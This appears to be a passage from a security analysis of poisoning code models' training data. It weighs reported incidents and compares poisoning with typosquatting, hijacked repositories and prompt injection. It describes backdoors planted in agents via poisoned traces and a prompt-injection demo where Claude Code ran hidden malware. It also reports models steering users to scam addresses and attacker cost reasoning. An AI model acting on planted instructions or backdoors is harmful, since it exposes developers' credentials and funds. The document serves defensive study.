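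The kind of payload may matter more than the scale. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they say they haven't shown that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings. They consider a coding agent that writes subtle flaws suited to each project particularly worrying, but they didn't test that case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. The failed attempt to plant obedience to harmful requests supports this, since that behaviour also required a fresh, coherent answer each time.

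Many payloads for code models fall between these extremes. A call that selects ECB mode is short enough to memorise, like a fixed command, but the clean corpus and perhaps post-training favour safer choices. A planted web address for an obscure service meets much less opposition. Of the payloads an attacker might put in a public repository, it most resembles the command that survived post-training in Hu and colleagues' agents, although even there the strong results took hundreds of thousands of documents.

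## Reported cases outside the laboratory

The best-known case outside the laboratory also involves a web address for an obscure service. In November 2024, ChatGPT gave a cryptocurrency trader a script that sent a thief the key to his funds, and security experts called it AI poisoning. That label is right only if the address came from the model's weights. ChatGPT could also have found it through a web search or guessed it. Most of the other reported cases are uncertain for the same reason, because people couldn't see what the model had trained on.

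### A fake trading service for Solana

In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the conversation from the chat log that the trader published. He asked ChatGPT for a Python script to buy a token, a small digital currency. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong network, Ethereum. When he told it to use Solana, it wrote a general script with a legitimate library. He then said the script had to buy through Pump.fun, a popular site for trading Solana tokens.

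Pump.fun had no official API through which other programs could send orders, so ChatGPT wrote code that called a service named SolanaApis and included the trader's private key in the request. Anyone who holds that key controls the account. Legitimate services don't ask for it, because a user can approve each transaction on his own computer and send only the resulting signature.

The script contained errors, so the trader debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes the thief had emptied the trader's wallet of about $2,500. The trader had used his main wallet, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, and GitHub quickly removed the fraudulent repository when he reported it. BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024), a blog post from that week, repeats a claim that the thief's wallet had held up to $75,000, which suggests there were other victims.

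There is good evidence that the thieves spread documentation for SolanaApis across GitHub, Stack Exchange, the blogging site Medium, and Postman, a platform for sharing APIs. The evidence that OpenAI trained on any of it is much weaker.

The dates are the main problem. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* quotes Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, as saying that someone had registered the service's domain two months earlier, so around September 2024. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. BornCity identifies the model only as "ChatGPT 4.0". If it was GPT-4o, the domain was registered about 11 months after the cutoff. A vendor can add material newer than the published cutoff in later training, but it would have had to collect the address, train on it and release the updated model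 within about two months of the domain's registration.

ChatGPT also seems to have searched the web. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate, the trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that the answer came from ChatGPT's new search feature. Chen and colleagues found that the fake service's documentation closely matched the trader's request, with the same words for Solana, Pump.fun and buying tokens. They attribute the model's recommendation to this match, but it would also have led a search engine to favour the page. They excluded search engines from their study, so if CryptoSlate is right, the study does not cover the incident that motivated it.

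A lucky guess is unlikely, because the code reached a working address and supplied the private key that the thieves wanted. Search is the best explanation of the three.

### The same campaign in 2025

Netcraft, which sells phishing detection, later found more of the operation. Its report, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes blog tutorials, forum questions with answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories promoting SolanaApis. Several GitHub accounts shared a project called Moonshot-Volume-Bot that contained the malicious API. The accounts had profile pictures, detailed biographies, linked social media and credible coding histories. Security Boulevard covered the report in July 2025 in *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns*.

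Netcraft says the attacker built these accounts so that AI training pipelines would index them, and that the campaign was working. As evidence, it cites at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools, including the code editor Cursor.

By 2025, the attacker's repositories could have been in some models' training data. They had been public since the previous autumn, and some newer models had cutoffs of January or March 2025. But the five victims could have found the project themselves or through an assistant's search. Netcraft doesn't identify the models involved or report that any of them produced the address with search switched off. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* more cautiously describes a campaign to poison "the training data or search functions" of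 coding assistants.

The campaign's design doesn't show that the attacker was aiming at training data either. A detailed profile makes a repository look trustworthy to a person browsing GitHub. Copying one project across several accounts is a poor way to fill a corpus, because near-deduplication would remove most of the copies. The victims' projects may be more useful for that, since they put the same address inside different programs. Netcraft warns that these projects are feeding back into training. They could, but there are only five, and even the experiments most favourable to the attacker needed hundreds of files.

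Chen and colleagues found that by August 2025 the thieves had also moved their main site to a new domain. A listing by the security company Gridinsoft, with a screenshot from June 2025, gives the new domain's age as six months. A search engine would soon pick up the new address, but a poisoned model would keep suggesting the old one, so a thief who relied on poisoning would have to keep control of the original domain.

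### Scam addresses in generated code

To find out whether the Solana incident was a rare accident, Chen and colleagues tested commercial and open models, without planting any data, for scam addresses that the models might already have learned in training.

The researchers started with two lists of known scam sites, about 307,000 entries in total, and found 28,570 pages that were still accessible. A language model read each page and wrote short programming requests based on it. The researchers sent these requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, extracted every web address from the resulting code, and checked the addresses with three commercial detection services. They counted a program as malicious if at least one service flagged an address in it.

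Three models wrote the requests and four test models answered all of them, making 12 pairings. The share of programs containing a flagged address ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 per cent across the pairings and averaged 4.24 per cent. In total, about 44,000 of 1.06 million programs contained one.

That doesn't mean that 4 per cent of ordinary code contains a scam. The instructions told the request-writing model to produce prompts likely to lead a language model to that particular page, and to include several of the page's keywords. The resulting requests therefore sit unusually close to known scams. If one in 10,000 real coding requests were like this, the rate across all requests would be

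0.0001 × 0.0424 ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. The one in 10,000 is invented, and Chen and colleagues don't estimate the true share.

The researchers then built a harder test from the 3,150 requests (1.2 per cent of the 265,114) that had made all four models produce a flagged address. They kept only a random sample of the requests that spelled out a known scam address, and three of the researchers then removed requests that weren't really programming tasks. They gave the remaining 1,377 requests to seven models released in 2025.

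| Model | Requests that produced a flagged address | Requests the model's filter refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests on which earlier models had failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the figures as stress-test results. The table doesn't show that safety got worse between the 2024 and 2025 models, since the two groups answered different sets of requests.

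The 1,377 requests were selected because GPT-4o had failed on them. When the researchers ran them again in November 2025, it failed on 50 per cent. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. The failure rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because selecting only failures also picks up answers that went wrong by chance.

When GPT-4o also had web search and instructions to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, its rate fell from 50.0 to 29.4 per cent. Search probably supplied the bad address in the Solana case, but with the right instructions it can also help remove one.

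### Recalled or guessed

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale. This follows only if the models memorized the scam addresses they produced. A model could also make up a plausible address for a service absent from its training data, and a scammer may happen to own that address.

Many of these requests name the service, which would make its domain easy to guess. All seven sample requests in the conference slides by Chen and colleagues do this. One asks for a program that trades through the "HalkBit API". A model whose training data never mentioned HalkBit could put the name into the usual pattern for an API address and produce the scammer's domain, since scammers tend to register domains that match their brands.

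The paper's worked example looks like a case of this. The prompt was for a script that used the API of a Bitcoin-mixing service, which hides where coins came from. The service's name is itself a web address, and the models built their API addresses from it, some using a separate subdomain and others a folder on the main site. Grok's code labelled its choice an "Assumed API base URL" and included a note to check the documentation. The detection services flagged all these addresses because they belonged to the same listed domain.

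Chen and colleagues cite the overlap between models as evidence of recall. In the first test, all four models produced addresses on the same 2,029 flagged domains, although three companies had collected their training data separately. The researchers take this to mean that every large crawl of the web picks up the same scams. But all four models received the same requests, some of which contained the domain. Of the 3,150 requests on which all four failed, 1,991 spelled out a known scam address, and the researchers don't report excluding these from the comparison. The overlap was much smaller for full addresses. All four models shared 1,119, while GPT-4o produced 4,713 that no other model did. Models that knew a service's real documentation should have agreed more often on the full address.

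The requests that didn't spell out an address are more informative. In tests of the seven newer models, they led to 1,853 flagged domains, 1,105 of which weren't in either of the original lists. The models may remember many scams that the lists missed, or their guesses may have landed on neighbouring domains that scammers had registered as variants.

Sixty-two previously unlisted domains were confirmed as scams and added to a blocklist maintained by MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet company. Chen and colleagues infer that these sites had probably been active for over a year, because the models' training cutoffs were no later than August 2024. This inference assumes that the models recalled the domains from their training data. If they guessed them, the sites could be newer. The domains' registration dates would help settle the question, as they did in the Solana case.

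Other research shows that models do guess web addresses. Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. They suggested 97 domains, of which 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that models consistently invent the same domains for real brands and that attackers register them. In the cases it tracked, Unit 42 had identified the invented domain 18 to 51 days before the attacker registered it, so the model could not have learned it from a scammer's page.

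A comparison of model sizes is also consistent with the models guessing addresses, though it is weak evidence. Google's open Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters produced flagged addresses on 34.9 per cent of the hard requests, and the 27-billion version did so on 41.2 per cent. A small model presumably remembers much less about obscure websites, so recall alone should have produced a larger gap. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller model's lower rate to weaker ability and shorter answers.

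Models seem likely to have recalled some of the more than a thousand domains, but nobody has measured how many. Asking for code that uses invented services with no web presence would give a baseline for guessing. Recall alone wouldn't show that someone attacked the training data, because scam sites are built to fool people and may end up in that data by accident.

The study also provides little evidence on whether a model will steer a developer to a malicious service he didn't ask about, which is the result an attacker would most want. This happened to the Solana trader, who asked about a real site, never mentioned SolanaApis, and received a thief's address. Most of the requests in the study appear to name the suspicious service already, so they mainly test whether a model will help a developer who has chosen it.

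### A package that existed only in one file

*The Mirage of AI Programming*, a Trend Micro article by Surana, Verma and Patel, describes how a developer might have asked ChatGPT for a function that lists the new functions in a file. In September 2023, ChatGPT twice answered that this needed "ts-migrate-parser", a package that didn't exist in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. An attacker could have registered the name, but the article doesn't report that anyone did.

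The researchers searched the web for the name and found one mention, in a text file in a public GitHub repository, added on 8 June 2023. They take this as a sign that ChatGPT hadn't invented the name from nothing and discuss the case as possible unintended data poisoning.

One mention is weak evidence. OpenAI would have had to collect the file, train on it and release the result within about three months, and even the small-scale experiments on code models needed at least 160 files. ChatGPT was already popular in June 2023, so whoever wrote the file may instead have copied the name from an earlier ChatGPT answer. Getting the same answer twice doesn't strengthen the evidence, since models often repeat made-up answers.

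Surana and colleagues acknowledge that the package may have been private with public documentation, and that they can't tell whether anyone intended to poison anything. They also note that outsiders can't distinguish a package the model invented from one introduced by poisoning while the training data is secret. The case is a better example of that problem than of an attack.

### A jailbreak that DeepSeek may have read

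A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The person known online as Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a GitHub repository. In early 2025 he found that DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its restrictions when a prompt told it to look up his writing about "liberating" models and apply it to itself.

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, published by the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) call this a real-world case of data poisoning. They argue that the model must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository in training, because the prompt worked without an internet connection. They add that another researcher, Dominick Romano, predicted in July 2024 that planted material would take about six months to show up in a model, which is roughly the gap they observed.

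Unlike the Solana case, this one rules out web search as the explanation. But the rest of the argument depends on a single prompt, and neither author examined DeepSeek's training data. The prompt may have worked because R1 was trained on news and social media posts about Pliny, even if the training data included none of his jailbreaks. Or R1's safeguards may have been so easy to bypass that the prompt would have worked whatever name it contained.

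Anyone can download R1, so these possibilities are fairly easy to test. A researcher could replace Pliny's name with an invented one and see how often the prompt still worked, or give the model the beginning of a distinctive passage from the repository and see whether it completed the passage accurately. Figueroa and Pliny do not report running either test.

Their claim also fits poorly with the failure of Zhang, Rando and colleagues to make models obey harmful requests by poisoning their training data, since one repository would be a far smaller share of DeepSeek's data than the poison was of theirs. The jailbreak texts could still have influenced R1 if they entered late in training, or if many people had copied them across the web. Even so, the post doesn't show that anyone published them to affect training rather than to share them with other people.

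### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain state their intent on the project's website, which Futurism quotes: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The project supplies links to buggy code, and website owners can hide these links in their pages for crawlers to follow. A source in the project told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies, and described the material as a weapon.

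Because this is a degradation attack, the material would have to make up a noticeable share of a vendor's corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 14 captures in Common Crawl, which is far too few. If each captured page held 1,000 tokens, poisoning 0.1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 10 million pages.

However, vendors also run their own crawlers, which may have collected more than Common Crawl did, and a search for the project's own address misses copies on other sites or in repositories. Futurism left open how widely people would adopt the method and whether companies could easily remove the material.

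The public would have difficulty detecting an effect on a commercial model because, unlike Halder and colleagues, it has no otherwise identical model trained without the poisoned data for comparison. Improvements in each new release could easily hide a slight loss of coding ability.

### Political terms and DeepSeek's code

One case closely resembles a hidden trigger but has no known attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the full, downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 short descriptions of a customer, such as a financial institution or a group based in Taiwan. It added one description at a time to the model's instructions and ran each task five times with each. A second language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human judge on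 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when no trigger words were present. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, this rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2 per cent. That is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

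The figure for Tibet comes from 250 answers, so chance alone can move the rate by about five points in either direction. Of the 121 descriptions, some would probably look unusual even if none had any effect. CrowdStrike reports that several results were statistically significant but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. It found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model, but that model was trained on R1's answers and may have inherited the behaviour.

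In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application had a working sign-up form and an administrator page, but did not check who could open them. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. It reported much milder flaws in a website R1 built for a football fan club. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

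CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules also taught it to associate these names with something bad, and that this carried over into its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek's own training caused the problem without an outsider planting anything.

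The finding is mainly a warning for anyone searching for poisoned models, because a test that compares a model's code with and without a particular word could flag R1 as sabotaged. But R1's pattern differs from that of the published attacks, which produce one chosen flaw and often raise its rate by tens of percentage points. R1's flaws were varied, which would make them hard to exploit, and the rise was modest.

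### The cases compared

| Case | Apparent aim | What someone documented | Evidence that poisoned training data caused the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolanaApis and ChatGPT, 2024 | Planted recommendation, for theft | Fake documentation on several sites and a $2,500 loss | Weak. The domain's age and the "sources" section point to web search |
| SolanaApis repositories, Netcraft, 2025 | Planted recommendation, for theft | Dozens of repositories and at least five projects containing the code | Weak. People or search tools could have found the code |
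| Scam addresses, Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Scams that target people, with no sign of an attack on training | Flagged addresses in 4.24% of programs written for scam-derived requests | Mixed. Some recall is likely, but guessing explains an unknown share |
| "ts-migrate-parser", Surana and colleagues, 2023 | None shown | Two answers naming a missing package, and one earlier mention on GitHub | Very weak. The model may have invented the name |
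| DeepSeek R1 jailbreak, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025 | Unclear. The jailbreaks were also usable directly | One prompt that worked without internet access | Weak. Nobody reported a control or examined the training data |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Degradation attack | Stated intent, and a few pages in Common Crawl | Open. An effect would be hard to detect without a clean model for comparison |
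| Political terms, CrowdStrike, 2025 | No known attacker | Vulnerable code rising from 19% to 27.2% with one description | None. CrowdStrike suspects a side effect of DeepSeek's own training |

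## How it compares with typosquatting, prompt injection and other routes

The thieves behind SolanaApis probably reached their victim through a web search, without any model having to learn their address in training. Other attackers have used equally direct methods. To compare these methods, suppose every attacker wants the cloud credentials on a software developer's computer, which would give access to the employer's systems.

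### Malicious packages

Developers install packages that others have published on registries such as npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. Typosquatting exploits this by offering a malicious package under a name that people might confuse with that of a real one.

SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* describes two packages uploaded to PyPI in January 2025, "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", which posed as tools for using DeepSeek's models but collected data such as passwords and access keys. The security firm Positive Technologies detected them within minutes and PyPI removed them within an hour, but by then they had been downloaded more than 200 times. Automated scanners also download new packages, so the number of real victims was probably lower. The attack required few resources, and the attacker apparently had an AI assistant help write the script.

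Attackers can also register the package names that models invent. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports that Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security asked several models 2,500 programming questions. GPT-3.5 had the lowest invention rate, at 22.2 per cent, and Gemini Pro had the highest, at 64.5 per cent. These models are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

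Several models repeatedly invented a Python package called "huggingface-cli". Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name and used a dummy package to separate real users from scanners. He counted more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. Models may not have caused all of them, because Hugging Face's real command-line tool had the same name, so people could have guessed the package name, and an Alibaba project's instructions included installing the package.

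The total also depends on how long the package stayed up. Its 30,000 downloads over three months average roughly 14 an hour. At that rate, a malicious package that PyPI removed within an hour, as it did with the DeepSeek ones, would have been downloaded about 14 times.

An attacker who takes over a real package doesn't need anyone to get its name wrong. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code stole cloud credentials whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the toolkit. Three security firms detected the attack. The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first.

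The package had 192,534 downloads a month, but the malicious versions were available only briefly. The Finnish outlet ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that PyPI removed them in under an hour. If downloads were spread evenly over a 30-day month, one hour would bring

192,534 / (30 × 24) ≈ 267

That is close to the figure for the fake DeepSeek packages. The victims were probably more valuable, though, because they included automated build systems with access to company clouds. Stolen credentials can also give an attacker access to more packages. Microsoft describes a worm called ChainDrop that spread through more than 400 npm packages by publishing malicious updates to them.

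### Malicious and hijacked repositories

Malicious repositories can harm developers directly, and they seem to last longer than malicious packages. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Island tied FakeGit, the campaign that led Gemini and ChatGPT to recommend a fake Walmart connector, to about 7,600 repositories and 6,600 accounts. Many of the repositories copied real projects and offered a download that installed software for stealing passwords and active logins.

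By July 2026, files in about 200 of these repositories had more than 14 million downloads. The number of victims could be far smaller, because automated programs may account for many of the downloads and not every download leads to an infection. AI agents also behaved inconsistently. When Island asked for a free add-on, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but included installation steps from a malicious repository. In other runs, it inspected that repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

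In June 2026, the Miasma worm spread by using stolen access tokens to add malicious files to public repositories that people already trusted. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* explains that the files stole credentials when someone opened the repository in certain code editors or AI coding tools. One maintainer traced the intrusion to a token created five months earlier, which still worked after he had replaced other tokens and rebuilt his laptops.

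SafeDep, a security company, published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June. Six days later, 86 of them, or 70 per cent, still carried the malware. Almost all the owners who had cleaned theirs had a security team. GitHub acted much faster on Microsoft's repositories. StepSecurity, another security company, reports that GitHub disabled 73 of them within hours of a malicious change to one, in an automated sweep that took 105 seconds. Microsoft later notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. Nobody has published a count of the people whose credentials Miasma stole.

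Prompt injection can make an AI tool run harmful code even when the repository contains none, so scanners and reviewers have nothing malicious to find in its files. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* describes a demonstration in which researchers at 0DIN built an ordinary-looking project whose set-up script fetched its command from elsewhere when it ran. Claude Code met an error during set-up, ran the script to fix it, and gave the researchers control of the machine. The victim would still have to open the project with an AI tool, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work.

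Vendors can also repair prompt injection weaknesses in tools they have already released. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI issued fixes after Novee Security hid instructions in GitHub issues, although SC Media reports that more than 100 public repositories had similar set-ups. Removing a learned behaviour from a model's weights would take much longer.

### Poisoned datasets, checkpoints and agent traces

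Some attackers could tamper with training more directly than by poisoning a public file. They could publish a dataset for others to fine-tune on, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). They could also corrupt agent traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's work that developers use to train other agents. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

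These routes can need very few poisoned samples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on 4,000 clean traces of an agent handling requests for a shop, plus some poisoned ones. With 40 poisoned traces, the trigger had no effect. With 80, the agent sent customers' details to an attacker's server in about 1 per cent of tasks, and with 100 it did so in 97 per cent. Another agent, which used websites, was trained on about 45,000 samples. The smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect on it was 225, and with 454 the attack worked in 99 per cent of tasks.

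These counts resemble the 160 files and 250 documents in the experiments on code and pretraining, but they come from much smaller training sets. The hundred traces were about 2.5 per cent of the data. They were also added in the last stage of training, so no further training could weaken their effect.

Screening the data helped little. The best of four models designed to flag unsafe content caught 7.8 per cent of the poisoned shop traces and also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean ones. In a separate test, Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models further on thousands of clean samples, and the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

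Their third experiment comes closest to poisoning through public repositories. The attacker plants instructions on a web page or in a tool, without touching the dataset, and a stronger "teacher" agent obeys them while producing traces for a student model. Training on these traces raised the share of tasks in which the student followed the planted instructions from 17 to 100 per cent for shop tasks and from 41 to 92 per cent for web tasks. One screening model removed 69 per cent of the poisoned web traces, but roughly 370 remained, more than the 225 that had been enough for some effect.

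An outsider might poison a commercial model this way if the vendor ran its agents on public repositories and trained on the results. But Boisvert and colleagues chose how often planted instructions appeared in the teacher's input, so their experiment doesn't show how many pages or repositories an attacker would have to control.

Backdooring a coding agent took more poisoned data. In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the Microsoft post, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved coding tasks. They added roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples (25 or 50 per cent of the number of tasks), each with a matching clean example. The model was meant to run a harmful command when the trigger appeared in a file or other result the agent read.

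On unfamiliar repositories, the attack succeeded in 33 to 63 per cent of tests at the lower amount and 84 to 95 per cent at the higher one. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then restored some of the models' lost coding ability but left the backdoor intact. The smaller model had an attack success rate of 96.2 per cent and beat its clean original on one of two coding tests. The larger one still scored below its original on both, unless the researchers excluded tasks that timed out.

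The attack depended on the model noting the trigger in its written reasoning. When the poisoned examples lacked those notes, success on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1 per cent or less. Defenders who can read the model's reasoning could therefore look for such notes.

An attacker with access to a model's stored weights may be able to implant a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that does this by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it, and comparing the altered weights with the originals exposes the change. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, said the "framing gets ahead of the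 evidence".

Poisoned checkpoints and datasets avoid most of the obstacles that a poisoned file in a public repository faces, but they work only if someone chooses to use them. They threaten developers who download open models and companies that fine-tune their own. Developers who use only a commercial vendor's model are largely unaffected, unless the vendor trains on outside data that an attacker has corrupted.

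### The routes side by side

The figures in this table come from the cases above and the earlier experiments. Entries without figures are judgements.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Certainty | Reach | Lifetime | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A free account and a short script | Almost none | High that a few people install it | Over 200 downloads of the fake DeepSeek packages | Under an hour | High |
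| Package names that models invent | The same, plus questions to find a name | Days | Depends on models repeating the name | 30,000 downloads in three months, for a harmless package | Probably short if the package is malicious | High if malicious |
| Taking over a real package | A stolen credential or other access | Almost none after that | High | Perhaps 270 downloads in an hour for agent-framework | Under an hour | High |
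| Malicious or hijacked repositories, including prompt injection | Many accounts, or stolen tokens | Hours to weeks | Uneven, since AI tools sometimes refuse | 14 million downloads for FakeGit, with unknown infections | Days to months | High for large firms, lower for small projects |
| Poisoned datasets, checkpoints and traces | From about 100 samples, or the use of one to five graphics cards | Until someone trains on the data or downloads the model | High once someone does | People who use the resulting model | As long as they keep the model | Low with content screening, higher with the original weights |
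| Poisoned code in public repositories | Between hundreds and millions of files | Months or more | Unknown, and probably low for complex payloads | Potentially every user of a commercial model | As long as the model is in service | Low for the files, unknown for the model |

Repository poisoning could reach more widely and last longer than the other routes. The other routes are faster, and the attacker can usually tell whether they have worked.

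### What an attacker could expect to earn

The value of a larger reach depends on the chance of getting it. Four of the eight links in the earlier chain for a poisoned file determine that chance. The file must be collected and survive cleaning, and the model must learn the behaviour and keep it through post-training. Publishing the file is almost certain to succeed. Whether a developer asks for the relevant code, accepts it and suffers an exploit varies from person to person, so those three links belong in the number of victims. To profit, the attacker also needs the vendor not to notice and remove the behaviour before anyone is harmed.

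If P is the chance that all five hold, N the number of victims if they do, V the average value of a victim to the attacker, and C the cost, the expected profit is

E = P × N × V − C

If each of the five links has a 50 per cent chance of holding, P is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, P is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Suppose the attack costs $5,000 in accounts, files and time and, if it works, produces 1,000 victims worth $100 each. Suppose also that each typosquatting attempt costs $200 and has a 90 per cent chance of bringing in 50 victims of the same value, and that the attacker makes 20 attempts in the time it takes to find out whether the poisoning worked. All these inputs are illustrative.

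| Attack | Chance of success | Expected income | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository poisoning, links at 50% | 3% | $3,125 | $5,000 | −$1,875 |
| Repository poisoning, links at 90% | 59% | $59,049 | $5,000 | $54,049 |
| Twenty typosquatting attempts | 90% each | $90,000 | $4,000 | $86,000 |

To match typosquatting, the poisoner would need about 1,500 victims if the links are strong and 29,000 if they are weak. Neither number is absurd for a model with millions of users. But a poisoner who needs income would face a very high chance of earning nothing, while a typosquatter can expect to earn something from most attempts.

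The weakest link limits the result more than any other. Suppose four links each have a probability of 90 per cent and a fifth has 10 per cent. P is then 6.6 per cent. Making the four strong links certain would raise P only to 10 per cent, while raising the weak one to 50 per cent would bring P to 33 per cent.

The weakest link in the attack probably depends on the payload. Models seem to learn easily to output gibberish after a rare trigger, but Hu and colleagues needed far more poison to make an agent run a command. An attacker can make learning more likely by adding poisoned files, but that takes more effort.

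Poisoning a larger corpus could cost far more if the attacker must supply a fixed share of it. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 million tokens of poison, or 0.1 per cent of the corpus, which would cost $1,500 at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens. The same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 10 billion tokens and cost $150,000, more than the $100,000 the attacker would earn in this example even if every step succeeded. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used would cost about $6. Whether ordinary criminals could afford some payloads therefore also depends on whether the attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents.

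### Who might still choose repository poisoning

This arithmetic treats the attack as a business with one target model, but several vendors may collect the same public files, so the attacker can try for all of them at no extra cost. With five vendors and a 3 per cent chance at each, the chance of poisoning at least one would be about 15 per cent if the outcomes were independent. They probably aren't, because vendors may share sources and cleaning methods, so the attack would tend to succeed or fail at all of them together.

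A victim may also be worth far more than $100 to the attacker. An intelligence agency might value access to one ministry or bank at $10 million. A 3 per cent chance of that is worth about $300,000, enough to cover even $150,000 of generated text. The agency can also wait for years, but patience alone doesn't explain why it would choose poisoning, because it could presumably steal a package maintainer's credentials with better odds.

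Secrecy might lead an attacker to choose poisoning over these other routes. PyPI removed the malicious agent-framework versions within an hour, and their discovery warned other potential victims, whereas a flaw suggested by a developer's own assistant looks like an ordinary mistake. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the known cases of sabotage may reflect survivorship bias, because nobody hears about the most successful operations. The lack of confirmed poisoning cases therefore doesn't prove safety, but it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened either, since there would also be no confirmed cases if nobody had tried.

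It is also hard for outsiders to check a commercial model for backdoors. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner doesn't work on proprietary models because it needs the model's files, though a vendor could run such a scanner on its own model. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same output, so it would suit a planted web address better than insecure code that varies from project to project.

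An attacker might also choose poisoning when the target installs almost nothing from outside. After the agent-framework theft, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advised companies to install packages from an internal copy of approved versions, delete build environments after each job and block connections to unapproved addresses. A company that did all this would be hard for typosquatters to attack, but its developers might still use a commercial coding assistant.

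Those precautions would also stop some poisoning payloads. If the company blocks unknown addresses, a planted web service can't receive the company's data, and the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment can't download its script. The attacker would have to plant insecure code instead, which is probably harder to teach a model and harder to exploit.

The Linux kernel doesn't draw on package registries the way most applications do, but AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* shows what an attack on it through a code model could look like. Its author trained models to repair flaws correctly in any project, but to add one harmless extra line when the code came from the kernel. The models recognised the kernel by its file paths and coding style, so nobody had to plant a trigger. However, the author trained the models directly, which an outsider publishing files can't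 do.

Criminals who already run malicious repositories for other purposes have a better reason to try poisoning. The FakeGit repositories catch people who browse GitHub and AI agents that search it, and the Solana thieves also spread their material where people and search tools would find it. Such campaigns can also try to poison a future model at almost no extra cost, so the expected profit from poisoning is positive even if the chance of success is tiny.

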